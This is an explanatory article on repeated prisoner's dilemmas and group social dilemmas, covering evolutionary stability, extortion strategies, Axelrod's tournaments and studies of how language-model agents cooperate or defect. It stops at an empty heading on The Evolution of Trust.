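# Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with many players, and when cooperation evolves among AI systems

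## Repeated dilemmas with two players and with many

A social dilemma is a game in which the players' own incentives lead to an outcome worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Game theorists have studied such games since 1950, mostly with people, animals or short computer programs as the players. AI agents acting for different users can now be players too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many AI assistants use the same online service through an interface that can handle only so many requests (a rate-limited API). Each assistant can send requests aggressively, which helps its own user, or hold back. If too many are aggressive, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and have no way to negotiate about fair use. They also decide too quickly and too often for users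 to approve each choice, so a user controls only the general instruction. In a similar real case, web crawlers gathering AI training data sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some of them went down.

### One round between two players

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the row player's points first. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments around 1980.

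| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Game theorists say that defection dominates because it earns more whatever the other player does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know its own payoffs to reason this way. Yet if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than cooperating, since each would average 2.5 a round.

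Current language models mostly defect in single-round dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four such dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, and all six defected throughout.

### Repetition and the last round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the players sometimes cooperated. John Nash, commenting on the draft report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible. Researchers still organise the subject around this distinction.

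In an open-ended match, another round follows each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating with this partner throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperation does at least as well when δ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, punishes defection less, because a player can defect once for 5, accept a single 0 while returning to cooperation, and then resume mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, δ must therefore be at least 2/3 for cooperation to do as well as defecting.

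Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. The corresponding values of δ are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two meet both thresholds, and the third meets neither. Meeting the thresholds makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by changing alone.

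If the players know the game will last exactly ten rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In round ten, neither has future rounds to consider, so both defect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It also applies if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros stopped every match at round 30 at the latest, which doesn't undermine cooperation as long as the players don't know about the limit.

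The logic is valid but depends on strong assumptions about what the players believe. Each must be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. Each must also keep believing this after, say, eight rounds of cooperation that a rational player would supposedly never have offered. Even a slight suspicion that the partner is playing tit-for-tat can make it sensible to cooperate until close to the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long fixed-length games behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

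Language models differ widely in how they play repeated games with a fixed end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on tasks that included ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine, then not at all in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Only Gemini's pattern looks like reasoning backward from the end, and it goes back only one step, since a model that followed the whole argument would have defected from round one. Affonso's design can't show whether Claude values cooperation itself or just doesn't apply the argument. For smaller models the second explanation looks right. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k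 Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters nearly always kept contributing its usual amount even when the prompt made the final round explicit.

So an experiment that announces its last round measures something different from one that leaves the end open. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes both designs, with matches of exactly 50 rounds and matches with a 5% chance of ending after each turn.

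### A large population is not a large group

A repeated dilemma can have "many players" in two senses. In the first, members of a large population meet in pairs, so every game has two players. Axelrod's tournaments had this form, and so do those of Payne and Alloui-Cros, where 24 agents play 276 two-player matches in each phase. In the second, a large group plays a single game, and each player's payoff depends on what all the others do. The assistants sharing an interface are a group in this sense.

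*Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) shows that results derived for two-player games with two strategies stop holding once there are more players and more strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) adds that a group interaction cannot in general be broken down into a sum of pairwise ones.

Repeated dilemmas in groups differ from those in pairs in two ways. When agents with fixed moves meet at random in pairs, the average advantage of cooperating over defecting changes linearly with the share of cooperators, so it can switch sign at most once. In a group, the change can be nonlinear, and the advantage can switch sign more than once. Responding to defection with defection also harms everyone who cooperated in a group, while in a pair it harms only the partner who defected. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016)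 accordingly starts from the premise that standard forms of reciprocity weaken in large groups.

### Three group games

Willis and colleagues use three games that together cover most of what researchers mean by a group dilemma. In each game, n players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 20 rounds. After each round they learn only how many players cooperated, not which ones. Below, c is the number of cooperators.

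In the public goods game, cooperating means paying one unit into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplier k and everyone gets an equal share, contributors or not:

payoff = k × c ÷ n, plus 1 for a defector

With k = 2 and four players, each player gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 2.5, while the three cooperators get 1.5 each. A contributor gets back only k/n of the unit they put in, here half, so the game is a dilemma whenever k is between 1 and n. If k exceeds n, a contributor gets back more than the unit, and there is no dilemma. In a group of 64 with the same multiplier, a contributor gets back about 0.03 of the unit. Tewolde and colleagues use the same formula with k = 1.5 for their three-player table.

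This game is close to the prisoner's dilemma. A single round can be split into pairwise exchanges, in which each contributor gives up a little to benefit each of the others. The two games differ when they are repeated, because in this one a player makes a single move per round for the whole group and cannot treat one member differently from another.

The threshold game, or collective-risk game, has a disaster in it. If at least m players pay towards preventing it, everybody receives a benefit k:

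payoff = k if c is at least m, plus 1 for a defector

Willis and colleagues set k = 2 and m at half the group. Defection no longer dominates, since a player gains by contributing when exactly one more contribution is needed. Otherwise the contribution is wasted, because either too few others contribute or enough already have. The group's total payoff is highest when exactly m players contribute and lowest when m − 1 do. In the latter case the contributions produce no benefit, so the total is lower than if no one had contributed.

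Suppose groups of four form at random, two contributors are enough, the benefit is 3, and each agent either always contributes or never does. If a share x of the population contributes, a player's one-unit contribution is decisive with probability 3x(1 − x)², so contributing raises a player's expected payoff when 9x(1 − x)² is greater than 1. That holds when x is between about 16 and 55 per cent. Contributors die out if their share starts below 16 per cent, but above that barrier the population moves towards a stable mixture in which 55 per cent contribute. A pairwise game with two moves can't have both a barrier and a stable mixture. The result also depends heavily on payoffs and group size. At a benefit of 2, contributing loses on average at every x. With 64 players and a threshold of 32, the chance of being decisive never gets much above one in ten, so the benefit would have to be about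 ten times the contribution before contributing could raise a player's expected payoff.

The common-pool resource is a fishery or forest, or arguably the spare capacity of a shared server. It starts with a stock S equal to its carrying capacity K. In each round:

payoff = S ÷ 2n for a cooperator, S ÷ n for a defector

The remaining stock is R = S × c ÷ 2n, which regrows to R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to a maximum of K. Take four players and a capacity of 16. If all four hold back, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If one defects, that player takes 4, and the next round begins with 13.5. If all four defect, each takes 4 and the stock is permanently gone. Over 20 rounds, the players do best if they all hold back until the final round and then take everything, which yields 42 each. If they all defect in the first round, each gets 4 in total. Unlike the other two games, this one carries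 its stock over from round to round, so defection in one round reduces every later payoff.

Willis and colleagues compare games this different by their welfare efficiency, which is total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total each game allows and 1 is the highest.

### How success gets copied

Evolutionary game theory explains where strategies come from through selection, meaning any process by which higher-earning strategies become more common. Selection doesn't require genes. The same mathematics covers people who imitate whoever is doing better, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. This might include users who switch to an AI setup that worked for someone else. Three rules for modeling selection are standard.

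Replicator dynamics treats the population as infinitely large. A strategy's share x changes at the rate x × (its payoff − the average payoff). In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 4x + 1. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative whenever both strategies are present, so it falls toward zero from any starting mix.

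Unlike the replicator equation, the Moran process includes chance. The population has a fixed size N. At each step, one member, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Eventually everyone has the same strategy, which is called fixation. The strategy of a single newcomer with the same fitness as the rest reaches fixation with probability 1/N. A lone cooperator among defectors in a one-round prisoner's dilemma has a smaller chance, but under weak selection that chance isn't zero, as it would be under the replicator equation.

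Payoff-based imitation usually takes the form of the Fermi rule, after a function in physics. A player looks at one randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At very high β the player always copies a better earner and never a worse one. Willis and colleagues use β = 1 with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this moderate selection, but it is fairly gentle, since even with the largest possible payoff gap the player has only a 73 per cent chance of copying a better earner and a 27 per cent chance of copying a worse one.

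### How AI systems come to play

In most experiments a language model chooses each move. Researchers give it a prompt containing the rules, payoffs and history so far, and it replies with a choice, often after some written reasoning. Affonso, Tewolde and colleagues, and Payne and Alloui-Cros all use this method. It lets the model react to anything and leaves a record of its decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 decisions with reasons attached. But every player needs a new call to the model in every round, which gets expensive in big groups, and a model may play badly only because it misread the history.

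Willis and colleagues instead have the model write a strategy once. The model is told to be either selfish or collectively minded, describes a plan in ordinary language, and then turns the plan into Python code that plays the game. The researchers collected 9,216 such programs from three models. Each program takes the history of play as input, so it can respond to what others do, and a developer can read it before deploying it. But the model can't revise the program during play if something unforeseen happens.

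The remaining route is reinforcement learning, which uses no instructions. A reinforcement learner starts with no strategy and adjusts its behaviour over many games towards whatever earned more reward. Learners trained independently on single-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting, as Tewolde and colleagues note from earlier work, because the payoffs favour defection. Games that unfold over time let agents react to each other, which can help or hurt cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent's overuse of a shared resource often leads others to take more as well, until the resource runs out. Because the payoffs are also the training signal, changing the multiplier in a public goods game changes what the agent learns.

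## What it means for a defector to win

A defector can win by scoring more than its partner in a match, by earning the highest average score across all its matches, or by becoming more common under selection. A strategy can win in one of these senses but not another. Tit-for-tat, for example, never outscores a partner, yet it can earn the highest average score and take over a population.

### Matches, averages and copies

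In any round a defector gets at least as many points as its partner, so a player who always defects never loses a match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects and the other cooperates, and the defector then gets 5 more points. A partner that starts defecting against tit-for-tat therefore gains 5 points on it. Both then defect until the partner cooperates again, and in that round tit-for-tat gains the 5 points back. So tit-for-tat never wins a match, but finishes level or exactly 5 points behind, however long the match lasts.

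Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, calls a strategy unbeatable if no opponent can average more than it does in an infinitely long match. Always-defect is unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, and so is tit-for-tat, because a 5-point deficit disappears in such an average. Ueda extends the idea to groups with a rule that copies the top earner's last move whenever someone else earned more. In a public goods game, a player who follows this rule and starts by cooperating defects forever once anyone else defects. This player is unbeatable, but an unbeatable player can still earn very little. Two players who always defect, for example, each get 1 point a round.

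A strategy's average earnings depend on how it does with every partner it meets, including copies of itself. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The table shows the row player's expected total payoff for a match.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

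If two tit-for-tat players and one defector play each other, the defector beats both opponents 14 to 9 but still comes last, with 28 points against 39 for each of the others. With two defectors and one tit-for-tat player, the defectors get 24 each and tit-for-tat gets 18. Which strategy scores highest therefore depends on who else is playing. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success also depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs.

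If members of a large population meet at random and the higher-earning strategy spreads, the outcome depends on how many play tit-for-tat at the start. When a share x plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns an average of 9 + 21x per match and always-defect earns 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat therefore takes over if x starts above 1/17, or about 6 per cent, even though it never outscores a partner. If x starts below that, always-defect takes over.

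Tit-for-tat isn't the best strategy by either of these measures. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained strategies all won standard tournaments against those opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, then took 164 strategies and calculated how likely each was to take over a population playing any one of the others. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. Many strategies that did well in two-player settings did worse in this test than strategies with long memories.

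### Who meets whom

In group games, defectors can earn more than the cooperators in their own group but less, on average, than cooperators across all groups. For example, suppose eight agents play the public goods game in two groups of four, with a multiplier of 2. One group has four cooperators, who earn 2 each. The other has one cooperator, who earns 0.5, and three defectors, who earn 1.5 each. Over both groups, the five cooperators average 1.7 and the three defectors 1.5. Cooperation tends to spread if agents copy high earners from the whole population, but tends to shrink if they copy only within their own group.

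The result depends on who is in which group. If one group has three cooperators and one defector, and the other has two of each, cooperators now average 1.3 and defectors about 2.17, even though no agent has changed its strategy.

A short calculation shows how much sorting cooperators need. Let p be the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's groupmates, and q the same share for a defector's groupmates. With groups of n and a multiplier of k, cooperators earn more on average when

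p − q > (n − k) ÷ (k × (n − 1))

The difference must exceed 1/3 for groups of four with a multiplier of 2. It is 0.47 in the first arrangement above and negative in the second. For groups of 64 with the same multiplier, it must exceed 0.49.

In a large population that mixes at random, p and q are equal. Defectors are as likely as cooperators to have cooperative groupmates, so the advantage disappears. Groups made up only of cooperators also become rarer as group size grows. If five-eighths of the population cooperates, about 15 per cent of random groups of four contain only cooperators, compared with less than one in a trillion groups of 64. To regain the advantage, cooperators need something that brings them together more often than chance would. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) lists networks, group selection and other spatial structures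 as departures from random matching. An operator who decides which AI agents share a server also sets p and q, even if unintentionally.

### Evolutionary stability

A strategy that has taken over a population may not keep it. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a test for this, which is whether the strategy is evolutionarily stable. Write E(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if one of two conditions holds for every other strategy J:

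- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so a rare newcomer does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself.
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so the newcomer does equally well at first but worse once newcomers start meeting each other.

The definition compares what two strategies earn against the same partner, not what two partners earn against each other. Adami and Hintze (2012) stress in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a strategy must therefore play well against itself.

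Always-defect is evolutionarily stable in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but no pure strategy (one that doesn't randomise) is stable in the repeated game. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* and concluded that it casts doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

When a pure strategy plays a copy of itself, the same sequence of moves always follows, so its responses to any other sequence are never used. A newcomer that differs only in those unused responses earns exactly the same in every pairing, so neither condition holds. Always-cooperate is such a newcomer among tit-for-tat players. Everyone cooperates and gets 30 points a match, so selection favors neither strategy.

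A tie like this sounds harmless, but it can let in a third strategy. García and van Veelen call the process an indirect invasion. With the ten-round payoffs above, it runs as follows:

1. Everyone plays tit-for-tat. A lone defector would earn 14 per match against their 30, so it can't spread.
2. Always-cooperate appears and, since it earns the same as tit-for-tat, its share drifts up and down by chance.
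3. A defector gets 50 points from each match with an unconditional cooperator. Once these make up more than 4/9 of the population, a defector averages over 30 and spreads.

A population of defectors can return to cooperation in a similar way. Among defectors, a suspicious version of tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies, earns exactly as much as they do, so its share can also drift upwards. A strategy that cooperates twice before copying can then enter, because the suspicious player copies its first cooperative move and both cooperate in the second round. With these payoffs, the new strategy earns more than the defectors once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population.

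García and van Veelen simulated this with strategies written as small programs, which mutations could lengthen, shorten or alter. The programs met in random pairs and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. In related work, they found that indirect invasions caused more than 80 per cent of the shifts in populations above 500, and as many as all of them in populations of 1,000. They argue that cleverer strategies wouldn't end the cycles, since the theory covers every possible deterministic strategy. The amount of cooperation depends more on which new strategies appear and how often.

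Because the population can switch between cooperation and defection, seeing defectors in the majority once is weak evidence that defection has won. A short simulation might end before the population switches to cooperation. The length of each phase depends on the payoffs and on the supply of new strategies, so the two phases may not last equally long.

Occasional mistakes change the theoretical result because they make every sequence of moves occur now and then, so no response stays unused. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. One candidate is win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with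 memory constraints*, it is evolutionarily stable when players move at the same time, errors are rare, and the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to what the cooperator gives up. If players take turns, none of the cooperative strategies the paper examines, which remember only the last round, is evolutionarily stable.

### Extortion

Always-defect never loses a match, but it earns little against a partner who retaliates. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that outscore a partner while giving that partner a reason to cooperate. These belong to a family called zero-determinant strategies, which let a player impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does and even if that player has a much longer memory.

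For an extortioner X and a partner Y, the relation is

s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1)

Here s_X and s_Y are average points per round, 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner's average exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does.

The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table gives a strategy from Press and Dyson that enforces a factor of 3. The table's middle column is the extortioner's gain above 1 in the last round, minus three times the partner's.

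| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Gain minus 3 × partner's gain | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last column equals the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of the middle column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance of cooperating is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this rule enforces the extortion equation. Because the chance of cooperating stays between 0 and 1, the additions and subtractions must cancel out over a long match. The middle column therefore averages zero, which is what the equation states.

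If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although that helps the extortioner even more. As χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the partner's approaches 1, which leaves the partner no reason to cooperate. When χ is 1, both players get equal scores, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces this.

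Press and Dyson tested an extortioner with a factor of 5 against a partner that kept making small changes to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94, while the partner's best possible score was 1.59. They wrote that the extortioner could set its strategy against such a partner and then stop paying attention. A partner that understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. This works only if the extortioner is paying attention and can change its strategy.

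An outside observer can also look for extortion in a record of play. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) measures how often a player cooperates after each of the four outcomes and calculates how far those rates are from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. The method works for players with any length of memory, and the paper applies it to a tournament of 204 strategies.

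### Why extortioners do badly against their own kind

If two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's gain above 1 point a round must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each gets 1 point a round, the same as two defectors. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet each other more often and earn less.

A rare extortioner with a factor of 3 does well among unconditional cooperators, earning 3.73 while they earn 3 from each other. A rare cooperator also does well among extortioners, earning 1.91 while they earn 1 from each other. A population with only these two strategies therefore settles at 4/9 extortioners. Extortioners fare worse against tit-for-tat, which earns 1 against an extortioner, as another extortioner would, but earns 3 against its own kind.

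Adami and Hintze examined a related zero-determinant strategy, which holds any partner's average payoff at exactly 2. Against Pavlov it averages about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2, so it wins the match. But two copies of it get only 2 each, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. In any mixture of the two strategies, Pavlov earns more on average. In the replicator equation, Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction from every starting share, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave similar results.

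An extortioner could avoid this problem by recognising its own kind and cooperating with them. Adami and Hintze gave their strategy a tag for this purpose and calculated that it could drive out always-defect if it started as more than 20 per cent of the population. They expected the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways around it, such as faking the tag. Recognition can also arise without anyone designing it. Some of the strategies that Knight and colleagues trained for evolutionary contests developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies identify each other, and these strategies were the best at resisting invaders.

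Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the most successful zero-determinant strategies are generous, the opposite of extortionate. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, describe both kinds with the formula s_X − O = χ × (s_Y − O), where s_X is the player's average payoff and s_Y is the partner's. The baseline O is the payoff from mutual defection for an extortionate player and the payoff from mutual cooperation, here 3, for a generous one. The generous player therefore takes the larger share of any loss. If χ is 3 and the partner's average falls to 2.5, the generous player's falls to 1.5. A generous player never outscores its partner, but two generous players get 3 points each.

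Stewart and Plotkin started populations of 100 with extortion strategies and let only zero-determinant strategies arise. On average, the populations evolved to generosity. When they allowed any strategy that remembers one round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. A robust strategy can be only so generous. By their formula, under weak selection in a population of N, its loss can be at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its partner's, which is nearly twice when N is 100 but only one and a half times when N is 5.

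The same contrast appears with human partners. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (Guo, 2014) describes an experiment in which people played against either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners beat every human they faced but earned less than the generous players.

Extortion can still help cooperation get started. Win-stay lose-shift has trouble entering a population of defectors, but an extortioner earns the same as the defectors and can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay lose-shift replaces the extortioners if the population is large enough. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortioners helped cooperation in this way without ever becoming the most common type.

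Extortion can last when the two sides of the game belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because an extortioner then never plays against another extortioner. If the other side adapts faster, it learns to cooperate while the slower side keeps extorting. In one simulation of hosts and symbionts, the slowly evolving hosts took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. An AI agent that a company rarely updates might gain a similar advantage over customers' agents that keep adjusting to it.

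### Why small populations reward harm

In a very small population, an extortioner rarely meets another extortioner because there are so few others to meet. The table shows what happens when one unconditional cooperator is in a population of extortioners with a factor of 3 and everyone plays everyone else.

| Population size | Each extortioner's average | Cooperator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
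| 3 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 1.91 |

The cooperator gets 1.91 from every match. Each extortioner does well only in its one match with the cooperator and gets 1 from every other match. Hilbe and colleagues give the same threshold for win-stay lose-shift, which always out-earns an extortioner if the population is larger than 1 + χ. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, selection no longer favoured extortion in populations larger than about ten.

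Small populations favour spite as well as extortion. Biologists call an act spiteful if it harms both another individual and the one who does it. When the population size is fixed, a strategy spreads by earning more than its competitors, so their losses help it as much as its own gains. Suppose an agent in a population of N gives up 1 point to make one other agent lose h points. The average score of the others falls by h ÷ (N − 1), so the agent improves its relative position if h is greater than N − 1. Destroying 2 points is enough in a population of two, but in a population of 101 the agent would have to destroy more than 100.

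Always-defect benefits from the same effect. Stewart and Plotkin use a formula for weak selection to determine whether a single newcomer's probability of taking over is above the neutral 1/N. With the ten-round payoffs, selection favours a defector replacing tit-for-tat in a population of two, neither strategy as a newcomer in a population of three, and tit-for-tat replacing defectors in populations of four or more.

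When only two strategies compete, selection rewards whichever outscores the other. As more strategies compete for the same places, selection increasingly rewards high average scores. The effect depends on the number of competing strategies, which can be far smaller than the number of agents in use. A developer who plays two AI agents against each other and keeps the higher scorer is selecting from a population of two. If one is a defector and the other plays tit-for-tat, the developer will keep the defector, even if thousands of copies of it then have to work with one another.

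## What The Evolution of Trust and Axelrod's tournaments show

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran around 1980. Nicky Case's free browser game *The Evolution of Trust* (2017) introduced more people to the same ideas. Tit-for-tat does better than always-defect in both, but only under some conditions.

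### Axelrod's tournaments

Fourteen game theorists submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in Axelrod's first tournament, and Axelrod added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the entrants knew the number of rounds in advance. Total points decided the ranking. A match earned each player 600 points if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect.

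Axelrod sent out these results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and the random program brought the total to 63. Each match was supposed to have a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after every move. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Rapoport re-entered tit-for-tat, and it won again.

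Axelrod then used the second tournament's scores to simulate an ecology, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to how well it scored against the current mix. No new programs could appear. Tit-for-tat ended with the largest share. Paul Harrington's entry, which came eighth in the tournament and was the only one near the top that wasn't nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, then died out once those programs were gone.

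Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates, which discourages other players from defecting repeatedly. It forgives, so cooperation can resume. And it is clear, so other players can work out what it is doing. Axelrod suspected that these properties would also succeed in a world where any strategy was possible.

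### How much the other entries mattered

Axelrod noticed that two low-ranking programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, largely decided how the nice programs ranked among themselves, and he called these two kingmakers. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who entered tit-for-tat) and colleagues reprint the full table of scores, in which tit-for-tat earned 597 points against Downing's program and grim trigger only 207. Both kingmakers defected at some point, after which tit-for-tat could return to cooperation but grim trigger could not.

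Recalculating the averages from that table without the two kingmakers drops tit-for-tat to eighth of the thirteen remaining programs, with 490 points, and puts Nydegger's program first, with 515. Leaving out either kingmaker alone also changes the winner.

Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and worked out the results for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25 per cent.

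The scores suggest that a small gain at the end is enough to win among players that otherwise cooperate throughout. In its match with tit-for-tat, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 600 points and tit-for-tat got 595. Those scores would result if both cooperated for 198 rounds and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program then defected twice. Axelrod still counted this program as nice. But if only the eight nice programs play each other, first place is just five points ahead of last, out of nearly 4,800. The new format therefore shows that tit-for-tat's first place was fragile, but not that the programs that beat it were much better.

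The payoffs also matter. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners, and an older study in which people's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 77 per cent across seven versions of the game.

### Reruns with hundreds of strategies

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so with different random numbers it might have won the original tournament and become the famous strategy. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of getting out of mutual or alternating defection, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem to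 play randomly or mostly defect.

The other entries suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and only the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before, and many had designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four strategies from a collection of 209 others. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on how many they added. But when they added all 209, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Most of the places above it went to strategies trained by machine learning rather than designed by hand.

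Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran an even broader test in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drawing random fields of 3 to 195 strategies about 11,400 times. Each field played four tournaments, with and without noise (random errors that flip a move), and with a fixed length or a random ending. No strategy did well in all four. In an earlier version of the work, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), tit-for-tat's median finish was about a third of the way down the ranking in fixed-length tournaments without noise.

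Axelrod advised players not to be envious, meaning not to try to outscore their partners, and not to be too clever. Glynatsi and colleagues instead recommend being a little envious, and they find nothing wrong with cleverness. They still recommend niceness in long or noise-free games, but advise more generosity when there is noise and quicker retaliation when matches are short. They also advise cooperating about as much as the rest of the field does, because most winners did. This last recommendation may confuse cause and effect, since any strategy that reciprocates will end up cooperating about as much as its partners. Tit-for-tat does this too, and it didn't win.

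Short matches favour defectors. When Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a match ending after each round take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, always-defect's median finish was in the top 2 per cent. Defecting strategies took over the top places once that chance reached about 10 per cent, or an average match of ten rounds.

### The rules of The Evolution of Trust

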